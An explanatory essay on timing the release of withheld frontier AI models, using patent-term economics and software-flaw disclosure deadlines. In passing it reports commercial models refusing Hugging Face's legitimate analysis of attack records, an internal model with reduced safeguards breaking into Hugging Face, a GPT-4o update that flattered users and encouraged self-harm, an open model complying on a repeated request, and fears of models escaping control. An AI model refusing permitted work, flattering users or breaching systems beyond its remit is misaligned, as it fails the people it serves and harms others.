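# How Long to Withhold Frontier AI Capabilities Before Release: Lessons from Patent Terms and Security Disclosure Windows

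## What withholding a capability means and who is affected

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given time, and the company that trains one usually learns of its abilities long before anyone else does. Some of those abilities may be dangerous. Withholding a capability means keeping some or all outsiders from using it for a while, so the developer must decide whom to exclude and for how long. Large developers' published safety frameworks mostly address whether a model is too dangerous to deploy at all. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) observes that these frameworks leave out the timing of release.

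In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public but gave it to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Nine weeks later the company released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

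The withholding period is the time between when trusted defenders could first use a capability and when the public gets it. Was a period of about nine weeks too short or too long? Economists have long asked the same question about patent terms, and security researchers have long asked it about the weeks a software company gets to fix a flaw before the public learns of it.

### Dual use

The same AI capability is often both dangerous and useful, a problem usually called dual use. Someone who wants to repair a flaw in a web browser must first find it, and so must someone who wants to break in. Anthropic made this point about Mythos Preview, and its chief executive makes it about AI in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he expects the same systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI.

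In some fields, a developer could perhaps remove only the harmful part of a capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which filtering the training data sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics that bear on biological weapons. It lists as an open question whether filtering can work where harm and benefit are closely intertwined, and gives the example of hacking and defending against hacking.

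Giving everyone the tool at once, in the hope that the two uses cancel, does not help much either. An attacker has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, and strike. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch (a software update that removes it), test it, ship it, and wait for people to install it, since it protects only those who do. Landolt and colleagues simulated this contest with both sides always holding the same model. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o (2024) to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall position barely changed. A panel of language models estimated the simulation's success rates from benchmark results, so the exact figures deserve little weight. It is easier to believe the mechanism, which is that AI speeds up the writing of patches but does much less to get organizations such as hospitals to install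 them.

### Four things a developer can hold back

The strictest choice is to let nobody use the model, including the developer's own staff. This is rare, and the closest current example restricts only one use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

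A withheld model is usually already in use inside the company. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate over whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Outsiders can still get some of the benefit if a company publishes what a model produces without releasing the model. For example, an unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Internal models can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model running in an internal security test with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. An internal model can also be stolen. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model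 internal doesn't make it safe.

A developer can instead hold back public use of a model that runs on its own servers, where users send it requests. This access can be partial, and many developers widen it in stages, from vetted users to the general public. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a programme with three tiers for security professionals, who apply for the level of access that suits their work.

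A developer can also withhold the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. The weights and the service can be released at different times. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot offered on its servers from July 16, 2026, eleven days before it published the weights. The weights of many frontier models are never published, so a model's withholding period means little unless we say what is being withheld.

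Finally, a developer can withhold or publish research findings whether or not it has released the model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described some of the flaws the model had found, all of which had already been patched. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the text behind it but lets the company show later that it had the text when it published the hash. It promised to release the details once a fix was in place.

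### What a developer can undo

A developer that offers a model on its own servers can reverse a release decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists ways the developer can keep control, which include monitoring and limiting use, cutting off abusers, improving safeguards and shutting the model down. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

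A release can be reversed quickly, but sometimes only crudely. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, one of which had been released publicly three days earlier. The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A suspension also doesn't undo what users have already obtained from a model, such as a way to break into a bank.

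A developer cannot switch off a model once it has published the weights. Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, which would have made the model harder to find. But every existing copy would have kept working, and its owners could have passed it on.

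*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer also has no central point from which to observe how the model is used. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help trace a modified copy to its source, but tracing a copy does not give them control over it. The safeguards are also easy to defeat. A user can delete a filter that sits outside the model, and can train the model itself to stop refusing with a little further training. Sometimes the user only has to repeat the request. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused requests during testing but complied when asked again.

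Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A small firm or a lone criminal may therefore be unable to use the model, at least until somebody makes a smaller version or computing gets cheaper.

A developer can publish private weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards, which seems a good reason to lean towards waiting under uncertainty. This reason is weaker for a hosted service, where the developer can correct a mistake after release. Waiting also causes a loss that cannot be undone, because people miss whatever they would have done with the model in that time.

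### Who gains and who loses from a longer wait

A longer withholding period helps defenders only if they have the model during it. Landolt and colleagues compare three policies: release to everyone, release to defenders first, and an embargo on everyone, which leaves both defenders and attackers with their existing tools. Only the second policy gives defenders a head start, the part of the withholding period when they have the capability and attackers do not.

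"Defenders" also covers a mixed group. The organisations on a developer's list benefit, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, or a hospital with one IT technician, may be shut out. Even defenders with paid access can run into restrictions. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the company's records contained real attack code. It finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it had downloaded. Commey, who recounts the episode, notes that nobody knows how often such refusals happen.

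Attackers differ at least as much. A state agency or a well-organised gang can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, use a foreign model or train its own model on a restricted model's outputs. Commey calls such attackers sophisticated. Withholding works best against the attackers Commey calls opportunistic, who will misuse a capability if it is readily available but otherwise go without.

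Commey models the capability that an immediate release adds to a group after *t* years as *q·e*^(−λ*t*), where *q* is how useful the AI model is to the group and λ is the yearly rate at which its members would otherwise get a substitute. The exponential term is the chance that they would still be without one. Commey's rates, which are illustrative and not measurements, imply an average wait for a substitute of about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for ordinary defenders. After one year, 39% of those attackers, 50% of the defenders and nearly all opportunists would still have nothing comparable. So if the AI model is equally useful to each group, release adds somewhat more to defenders than to sophisticated attackers, and most to opportunists.

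Which group gains more from release depends on the rates. If attackers need five years on average and defenders need eight months, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders. Much of the argument about withholding is about these rates, which no one has measured well.

A developer that withholds a capability earns less, and its competitors come closer. The delay cost is what the developer or society loses for each day of withholding. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and called a recent six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That delay was to a model's training, not its release, and Amodei has an interest in the sacrifice looking large, but six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that short. In return, the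 developer gets time to test the model and build safeguards, and is less likely to be responsible for a disaster.

Rival developers mostly gain when another developer withholds a capability, since they can catch up or win customers in the meantime. The exception is a model that helps with AI research. If its owner keeps using it internally, a longer wait may widen the owner's lead, so rivals would prefer that it be released.

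Withholding a capability can both hurt and protect ordinary users, who have no say in how long the wait lasts. They go without a better tool for work, study or medical research, and if the weights stay private, they also miss what AISI lists as the benefits of open models: data that never leaves the user's machine, freedom to adapt the model, and a version no company can alter or withdraw. But they are also the people whose bank accounts and medical records the defenders are trying to protect.

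### Toner's adaptation buffer

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, helps explain what withholding a capability is for. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good laptop in a couple of years. Concerns about terrorism involve a fixed level of performance, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

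She therefore rejects the proposal of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to prevent such capabilities indefinitely from spreading by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparation need not involve AI. Her examples, which she offers as a layperson's sketch, include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

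The buffer ends when a comparable model becomes widely available, whether or not anyone has used the buffer, and no single developer decides when that happens. A company that keeps withholding a capability after an equivalent model is free to download still delays its own customers, but it no longer delays attackers who can run that model. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in one that anyone can download. AISI put this lag at four to seven months for hacking skills in mid-2026.

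Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for a time, delay its end. Better forecasting makes it start earlier, since people can begin preparing for a threat as soon as they foresee it. Forecasting seems underrated, because it doesn't restrict anyone's access.

She acknowledges that the buffer may be too short or the adaptation too hard, and both concerns are serious. Some of what she lists could be done in a few months, but a universal flu vaccine surely could not. The argument also covers only misuse by people. Giving hospitals extra months to update their software does not address the danger that the model itself escapes control, which some of the employees Mills spoke to fear.

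### Why patents and disclosure deadlines look like the same problem

A patent gives an inventor an exclusivity term, a period fixed by law during which only the holder may exploit the invention. Society pays higher prices during the term and gets more inventions in return. When a researcher reports a software flaw, the vendor gets time to fix it before the researcher makes it public. Users are exposed to a danger they don't know about, but a patch may be ready by the time the flaw is disclosed. When a developer withholds an AI model, the public goes without a useful tool while defenders prepare.

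In each case, every day of a temporary restriction brings some benefit and does some harm. The first days usually bring the most benefit, so there should be a point at which another day does more harm than good. This structure is tempting to borrow because economists have already worked out how to find that point. Commey borrows it from the theory of disclosure deadlines, as do Landolt and colleagues. Commey replaces attackers who rediscover a flaw with attackers who obtain a substitute model, and the vendor who writes the patch with defenders who put protection in place.

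Withholding a capability differs from holding a patent mainly in who bears the burden. A patent benefits its holder for as long as it lasts, so holders want long terms and the law has to set a maximum. Withholding is usually a burden on the developer, and most of the benefit goes to strangers who are spared attacks on their systems. Without a rule, a developer in a race will tend to release too early, so a rule to correct this would have to set a minimum. The law also protects a patent holder from rivals for the whole term, whereas nothing prevents a rival laboratory from releasing an equivalent model while the developer is still withholding its own.

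A company that keeps its weights private while selling access protects its subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent. Commey points out that these benefits continue whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Such a company may withhold its weights for longer than is good for society and describe the choice as caution. A company trying to undercut a competitor's product or set a technical standard may instead publish its weights too soon.

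## How economists find the best length for a patent

An invention costs much more to develop than to copy. Without protection, rivals copy it, the price falls towards the cost of production, and the inventor may never recover the money spent on research. A patent stops rivals from copying the invention for a fixed number of years. The United States first set the term at 14 years in 1790, following English law, which had based it on the time needed to train two sets of apprentices (Bertolotti, 2025, *Patent Term, Innovation, and the Role of Technology Disclosure Externalities*). The standard economic method for choosing the term goes back to *The Optimal Life of a Patent* (Nordhaus, 1967).

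### Nordhaus's trade-off

Adding a year to the patent term makes some research projects profitable that would otherwise have lost money, so society gets more inventions. But the extra year also prolongs the monopoly on every invention that firms would have made anyway. A monopolist charges more than the product costs to make, so some people who would have paid that cost go without. Economists call the value they miss the deadweight loss. The monopolist's profit is not part of it, because that money only moves from buyers to the inventor.

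Gallini and Scotchmer (2001) write in *Intellectual Property* that someone who cared only about encouraging inventions would make patents last forever, while someone who cared only about low prices would abolish them.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, simplify Nordhaus's model. They assume that profits and social values grow at the rate at which people discount the future, so a year of profit counts the same whenever it comes. They also assume that research takes no time and that profit drops to zero when the patent ends. A firm then takes on a project if the chance of success, times the years of protection, times the yearly profit, is at least the cost of the research.

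A slightly longer term moves a few more projects past this threshold. Society gains the value of each new invention over its whole useful life, minus the deadweight loss during the term and the cost of the research. But society also bears additional deadweight loss on all the inventions that would have been made anyway and are still useful when the old term would have ended. The term is best when the gain from extending it slightly equals the loss.

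Different industries should therefore have different patent terms. In one example, Budish and colleagues suppose that without patents, firms would still develop most software but would abandon many drugs. In that case, drugs should get longer protection than software.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that every invention is useful for *L* years. It earns its owner *π* a year under patent. It is worth *v* a year to society under competition but only *v* − *d* under monopoly, so *d* is the yearly deadweight loss. All projects succeed, but some cost more than others. A patent that lasts *t* years gives the owner a reward of *πt*.

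We also need to know how strongly inventors respond to the reward. We measure this with the elasticity, ε. If the reward rises by 1%, the number of inventions rises by ε%.

Now lengthen the term by a small amount, Δ. The reward grows by the fraction Δ/*t*, so the number of inventions grows by the fraction εΔ/*t*. Each of these extra inventions must have cost almost exactly *πt* to develop, since a cheaper one would already exist and a dearer one would still not pay. Society's net gain from each is therefore *vL* − *dt* − *πt*. Meanwhile, each existing invention costs society a further *d*Δ. At the best term the two effects balance:

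ε(*vL* − *dt* − *πt*) / *t* = *d*

Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = ε*vL* / (*d*(1 + ε) + ε*π*)

If the result is greater than *L*, the best term is simply *L*, because protecting an obsolete invention achieves nothing.

Suppose that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and that copies cost nothing to make. Then *v* is twice *π* and *d* is half of *π*. *IP and Market Size* (Boldrin and Levine, 2003) derives the same ratios. If inventions last 20 years, the best term is 6.2 years with an elasticity of 0.1, 11.4 years with 0.25, 16 years with 0.5, and the full 20 years with 1 or more.

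The best term depends heavily on the elasticity ε, but getting ε wrong does less damage than one might expect. If ε is really 0.1 and the government picks 11.4 years because it thinks ε is 0.25, society gets about 3% less net value than it would at the ideal 6.2 years. A 20-year term would lose about 13%. Small errors in the term lose little because the gains and losses from changing it nearly cancel near the optimum.

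The gains from a longer term also shrink quickly. At an elasticity of 0.25, a one-year term already yields more than half of the inventions that an 11.4-year term would, and extending the term from 11.4 to 20 years adds only 15% more. This result comes partly from assuming that the elasticity is the same at every term length, which nobody has verified for very short terms.

### How strongly research responds to a longer term

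To measure ε, a researcher has to know about inventions that left no record because nobody made them. Budish and colleagues describe these as inventions that were scientifically feasible but that no firm developed because the patent term was too short.

Economists have mostly studied what happened when countries changed their patent laws. Budish and colleagues review the main studies. Sakakibara and Branstetter studied Japanese firms after Japan strengthened its patents in 1988 and found no sign of additional research. Qian found a similar result for drug patent laws in 26 countries, as did Lerner for major patent law changes in 60 countries over 150 years.

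These results are weaker evidence than they look. A Japanese firm that sells worldwide gets only part of its income from Japan, so a change in Japanese law may barely alter its plans. Foreign firms that sell in Japan may also respond, but a study of Japanese firms won't measure their response. And governments often change patent law as part of a trade deal, which also exposes domestic firms to new competition.

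A change in a very large market should be more informative. In June 1995 the United States moved from a term of 17 years after the grant of a patent to one of 20 years after the application. An application therefore gained a year of protection if the patent office took two years to process it, and lost a year if the office took four. Abrams compared fields with fast and slow processing and found that 114 extra days of protection were associated with 21% more patent filings, which works out to 66% for a full year.

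Budish and colleagues are cautious about this result, as Abrams was to some extent. Many firms timed their applications around the change, so some of the extra filings may have been the same inventions filed at a different date. A longer term also gives firms more reason to patent research they have already done.

Bertolotti studied the same reform and accounted for its timing. American firms knew by the end of 1992 that the change was coming. In fields where many patents stood to lose protection, inventors hurried to file under the old rules, and patenting there stayed higher for at least five years after the reform. Bertolotti argues that the early burst of inventions gave other inventors something to build on. Without accounting for this effect, the threat of shorter patents appears to have encouraged innovation. After controlling for each field's recent history, he finds that an extra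 year of protection raises innovation by 20.9%.

Budish, Roin and Williams had earlier studied how patent length affects research without relying on a change in the law. Drug companies usually file for a patent before they begin clinical trials, so a long trial uses up part of the term. Trials of cancer drugs generally have to show that patients live longer, which takes less time when patients have a short life expectancy. They found more research where trials were shorter. If the extra patent time explains the whole difference, another year of protection raises research by 7% to 24%. They rightly call this a very strong assumption, since a company may prefer quick projects for other reasons, such as getting its money back sooner. In 2016 they wrote that economists had "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on the question.

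Multiplying the effect of one year by the length of the term converts these estimates into elasticities. At 17 years, an effect of 7% a year gives an elasticity of about 1.2, and Bertolotti's estimate gives about 3.6. In the worked example, either elasticity would justify protection for the full 20 years, while the Japanese result, read literally, would justify no protection.

Boldrin and Levine used a different method and got an answer in between. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, so economists can estimate what patents are worth from owners' decisions to renew them. Boldrin and Levine used such estimates for four German industries to see how many patents fall at each level of value. If few inventions are close to breaking even, a longer term will prompt few new ones. For the least valuable patents, they found elasticities from 0.14 in pharmaceuticals to 0.32 in engines, which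 would mean best terms of about 8 to 13 years in the example. For the next group up, the elasticities run from 0.53 to 0.95, and the best terms from 16 to nearly 20 years.

They argue that the low figures are the relevant ones, because changing the term affects only inventions near the threshold. As markets grow, poorer ideas cross that threshold, so they conclude that terms should get shorter over time. But their data describe existing patents, and they must assume that inventions within an industry cost about the same and that inventors can foresee what they will earn, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

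The idea that the gains from longer terms eventually run out has somewhat better support. *Effects of Patent Length on R&D* fits a model of the whole American economy to, among other things, how fast the profits from patents decline. It reports that terms beyond 20 years would add almost no research, while shorter terms would cut it significantly.

### Length against breadth

A government can also reward inventors by making a patent broader, so that it forbids more. Gilbert and Shapiro (1990), in *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, show that under certain conditions the best patents last forever but are narrow. They treat breadth as the patent holder's power to raise the price, and their result holds because deadweight loss grows faster than profit as the price rises.

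Suppose the inventor in the worked example, which has straight-line demand, may charge only half the monopoly price. Profit falls by a quarter, but the yearly deadweight loss falls by three quarters. Sixteen years at the lower price therefore give the inventor the same total profit as 12 years at the full price, but cause only a third of the total deadweight loss. The same reasoning favours spreading the reward over as long a time, and at as low a price, as possible.

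Klemperer (1990), in *How Broad Should the Scope of Patent Protection Be?*, defines breadth differently, as how similar a rival product may be to the patented one. A narrow patent lets rivals sell near substitutes, and some buyers settle for a cheaper version they like less. A broad patent prevents this, but it lets the owner charge more, and some buyers stop buying this kind of product altogether. Long, narrow patents are better if the main danger is that buyers leave the market, while short, broad ones do less harm if buyers would mostly switch to an inferior version.

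Rivals' responses to a patent can also reverse Gilbert and Shapiro's conclusion. Gallini (1992), in *Patent Policy and Costly Imitation*, considers rivals who "invent around" a patent by developing a product that does the same job without infringing it. Suppose this costs a rival $30 million and would earn it $5 million a year until the patent expires, when anyone can copy the original for free. If the patent lasts five years, the rival does better to wait. If it lasts more than six, the rival does better to invent around it, so the extra years bring the inventor competitors instead of more profit. The rival's $30 million is also largely wasted, since society already had a product that did the job. Gallini concludes that patents should be broad enough to keep imitators out and last only long enough to provide the inventor's reward.

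Her conclusion assumes that the patent owner does nothing while imitators enter the market. Gallini and Scotchmer discuss Maurer and Scotchmer's objection that the owner could sell licences to would-be imitators. Licensing would save both sides the cost of inventing around the patent, and would restore the case for long, narrow patents.

Izhak, Saxell and Takalo (2020), in *Optimal Patent Policy for Pharmaceutical Industry*, tested Gallini's mechanism on American drugs. Since 1984, generic drug makers have been able to seek approval before a patent expires by arguing that the patent is invalid or that their product doesn't infringe it. The 1995 reform shortened the effective term by 17%, relative to other patents, for patents that had spent at least three years in the patent office. Early generic entry against them fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. A 1999 law lengthened the terms of such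 patents by 10%, and early entry rose by seven points. On average, one more year of protection raised early entry by about five points.

Broader patents seemed to reduce entry by about two points, though Izhak and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive because the patent office does not assign examiners entirely at random. They recommend shorter and broader drug patents. Their results on length fit Gallini's theory well, but getting a patent declared invalid in court is different from inventing a way around it. Their analysis also leaves out the effect of patents on later inventions.

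Economists have not settled the question since. Meller (2022), in *Patent Length and Breadth as Policy Instruments*, reviewed ten years of models and found that finite patents are better in some and infinite patents in others, with similarly varied results on breadth. The results differ partly because "breadth" means a price in one model and a cost of imitation in another.

### What a short restriction does to later research

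Nordhaus's model treats each invention as separate. In practice, inventors build on one another's work, and a patent on one invention may hold up the next. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) argues that even inventors may be better off without patents when they build on one another's work and pursue different lines of research. It cites the software industry as evidence.

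The human genome provides an unusually good test, and the restriction lasted two years at most. The public Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, put the genes it sequenced in the public domain. A private company, Celera, started its own effort in 1999 and released an incomplete draft in 2001. By 2003 the public project had resequenced everything in that draft, which made the data free to everyone. Until then, Celera used contracts to control the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but large institutions paid for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence.

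Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed the 1,682 genes that Celera had held, about 6% of all known genes. By 2009, these genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap existed before Celera did anything. The public project had gone first for genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, a shortfall of roughly 20% to 30% remained. She also followed the same genes over time and found that publications on a gene rose once it became free and stayed higher.

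Her cleanest comparison is among Celera's own genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict in which year it was sequenced again. The 2003 genes soon attracted as many new papers a year as the 2002 genes. But scientists still knew less about their links to diseases and other traits when the data ended in 2009. The results are consistent with an extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

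In principle, Celera and its customers could have agreed on licences that let all worthwhile research go ahead. Williams suggests that bargaining problems hindered such agreements. Companies often negotiated a licence only after they had spent money on a product, when Celera could demand a large share of the profit. Even so, pharmaceutical companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for data that they knew would soon be free because, as Celera's founder Craig Venter explained, "they didn't want to wait for it."

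Williams's estimates take Celera's entry as given, so they don't prove that the world would have been better off without the company. Many observers think that competition from Celera sped up the public project, and if so, genetic research as a whole may have come earlier.

Later evidence on whether patent protection slows research is mixed. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found no important effect on later research, on average. *Intellectual Property Rights Protection and Innovation* (2025) finds that giving American patents extra time to make up for delays at the patent office reduced later innovation, and that longer extensions reduced it more. I think even a brief restriction can do lasting harm, but the form of the restriction matters a great deal.

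### What carries over to AI

The patent terms in this literature can't be applied to AI models, but some of the reasoning can. If defenders repair the most dangerous flaws first, the gains from a longer wait should tail off, as they do with a longer patent term. The harm from extra waiting does not shrink in the same way. A longer patent term prolongs the monopoly even on inventions that needed no further encouragement, and a longer withholding period keeps a model from everyone, even after most defenders have finished their work. The Celera study suggests that some of the harm may remain after release, if outsiders never make up the research they could not do in the meantime.

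The developers and thieves who can end Toner's adaptation buffer play a similar role to Gallini's imitators. If they behave the same way, they will respond to a longer wait by trying harder to copy or steal the capability, because they have more to gain from it. A calculation that treats the diffusion lag as fixed would then overstate the value of long waits.

Patent breadth also has a counterpart in AI release, since a developer can restrict some uses or users for a long time instead of restricting everyone for a short time.

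In the patent model, all the benefit of a longer term comes from inventors' response to a larger reward. The elasticity ε measures this response, and when it is zero, the formula gives a term of zero. This benefit does not carry over to withholding AI models, which usually costs the developer money. A long compulsory wait would therefore weaken the incentive to build such models, if it affected that incentive at all. The case for withholding has to rest on the harm that defenders prevent during their head start, so a formula for AI needs a variable for that harm in place of Nordhaus's elasticity.

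A developer that withholds a capability also cannot stop rivals from releasing it, whereas a patent owner can sue even someone who came up with the invention independently.

Patents also spread knowledge, because the inventor must publish how the invention works in exchange for protection. Others can learn from it long before they may sell it. *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams, 2017) lists this disclosure among the main things to measure when judging a patent system, and Bertolotti's results suggest that it can keep innovation higher for years. A developer that withholds a model need not publish anything about how it works. Celera let academics study its data for free, which is more access than most outside researchers get to a withheld model.

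## How a disclosure deadline for a software flaw is set in theory

A patent term encourages research by raising the reward for it, while a disclosure deadline presses a software company to fix a flaw sooner than it otherwise would. Someone who finds a flaw can report it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which acts in the public interest by passing reports to vendors and later publishing them. The coordinator can't write the patch and can only decide how long to keep the flaw secret, a time known here as the protected period. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked how long this period should be.

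### The coordinator, the vendor and the attackers

The coordinator announces a protected period of *T* days, and the vendor then chooses the day *τ* on which it will release a patch. A faster patch costs more to develop, so the development cost *C*(*τ*) falls as *τ* rises. Attackers find the flaw on their own by day *x* with probability *F*(*x*). If the vendor has not released a patch by day *T*, the coordinator publishes the flaw and every attacker learns of it.

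Let *L*(*s*) be the total loss to customers if attackers can use the flaw for *s* days before the patch arrives. If the vendor meets the deadline, the expected loss is:

∫₀^*τ* *L*(*τ* − *x*) d*F*(*x*)

In words, take each day on which attackers might find the flaw, work out the loss from then until the patch, and weight it by the chance that they find it on that day. If the vendor misses the deadline, the expected loss is:

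∫₀^*T* *L*(*τ* − *x*) d*F*(*x*) + (1 − *F*(*T*)) *L*(*τ* − *T*)

The first term covers attackers who found the flaw during the protected period, and the second covers those who learned of it from the coordinator on day *T*.

The vendor bears only a share λ of its customers' losses, through lost sales and a damaged reputation. It therefore picks the *τ* that minimises *C*(*τ*) plus λ times the expected loss, whereas the best *τ* for society minimises *C*(*τ*) plus the whole expected loss. Each extra day spent on the patch saves the vendor money but exposes its customers to more risk. If λ is a quarter, the vendor ignores three quarters of that risk and patches too late.

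Disclosure at the deadline raises the expected loss from each further day without a patch. Suppose customers lose a fixed amount ℓ for every day on which attackers know of the flaw and there is no patch. While the flaw is secret, the expected loss on day *x* is only ℓ*F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that attackers have found the flaw by then. After disclosure it is ℓ. If attackers had a 20% chance of finding the flaw by the deadline, the expected daily loss becomes five times as large when the coordinator publishes, and so does the vendor's share of it. The vendor will therefore try to finish the patch in time, as long as it believes that the coordinator will really publish.

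### Why the best deadline usually lies in between

An invented example shows the size of these effects. The cost of a patch is inversely proportional to the time the vendor takes, so a patch costs $1 million if it takes 60 days and $2 million if it takes 30. Customers lose $100,000 a day once attackers know of the flaw, and the vendor bears a quarter of that. Attackers need 200 days on average to find the flaw unaided, and their chance of success is the same each day.

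| Protected period | Day of patch | Development cost | Expected loss from attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instant disclosure) | 49 | $1.2m | $4.9m | $6.1m |
| 30 days | 49 | $1.2m | $2.1m | $3.3m |
| 51 days | 51 | $1.2m | $0.6m | $1.8m |
| 70 days | 70 | $0.9m | $1.1m | $2.0m |
| Secrecy until the patch is ready | 84 | $0.7m | $1.5m | $2.2m |

Under instant disclosure, the vendor works as fast as it ever will but still takes 49 days to fix the flaw, and attackers can use it that whole time. A short protected period removes some of those days of exposure without slowing the vendor down. A deadline later than day 84 has no effect because the vendor would have finished by then anyway, but a slightly earlier one speeds up a vendor that was too slow. The best deadline is therefore between zero and 84 days, in this case 51 days.

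The vendor loses about $230,000 from the 51-day deadline compared with secrecy, while its customers gain about $700,000. This loss helps explain why vendors ask for more time.

Setting the deadline too short costs more than setting it too long by a similar amount. A 30-day deadline is three weeks too short and costs about $1.6 million more than the best one, which makes it worse than having no deadline. A 70-day deadline is almost three weeks too long and costs less than $200,000 extra. A coordinator that doesn't know how fast the vendor can work should probably err on the long side.

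The best policy lies in between, with two exceptions. A vendor that bears the whole loss (λ = 1) chooses to patch on day 51 even without a deadline, so the coordinator may as well keep the flaw secret until the patch is ready. If the vendor bears none of the loss (λ = 0), it doesn't care when the coordinator publishes, so a deadline exposes customers without speeding up the patch.

Between these extremes, the example implies that the coordinator should give more time to a vendor that cares less about its customers. If the vendor bears only a tenth of the loss, it won't patch before day 77 whatever the coordinator does, and the best deadline moves from 51 days to 77. But openly giving slower vendors more time would reward vendors for seeming slow, which is a reason to prefer one deadline for everyone.

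With a constant daily loss, a well-chosen deadline always falls on the day of the patch. In the more general model of Arora and colleagues, it only sometimes does. If daily losses grow the longer attackers have known about the flaw, publishing earlier increases the loss from each later day of delay. The coordinator may then choose a deadline it expects the vendor to miss, because the higher losses will lead the vendor to miss it by less.

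### Better patches and self-protection

A patch can break other things on a user's computer, so people may be slow to install one they don't trust. Arora and colleagues extend the model by letting the vendor choose the patch's quality, which determines how many users install it. In the extended model, a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch, although vendors often ask for more time on the grounds that a rushed patch will be a bad one. A vendor under less pressure can spend the extra time on testing, but it can also use it to do the same work more cheaply.

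Their other extension concerns users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature. They can do this only once they know about the flaw, so disclosure helps them directly. Arora and colleagues find that this gives the coordinator more leverage and justifies a shorter protected period.

The shorter period isn't good for everyone. A bank with a security team can switch off the affected feature the same afternoon, but a small shop may not hear of the announcement and now faces attackers sooner. Work-arounds can therefore sometimes leave society worse off overall. They may also weaken the pressure on the vendor, which has less to lose from a late patch once its biggest customers have protected themselves.

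### When a deadline doesn't produce the patch

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007), in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, are less confident in deadlines. They find that a deadline does not always cause a vendor to release a patch. The example above suggests that some vendors may patch in time anyway, while others may not patch even under the threat of full publicity. A coordinator who sees a patch arrive just before the deadline can't easily tell whether the deadline caused it.

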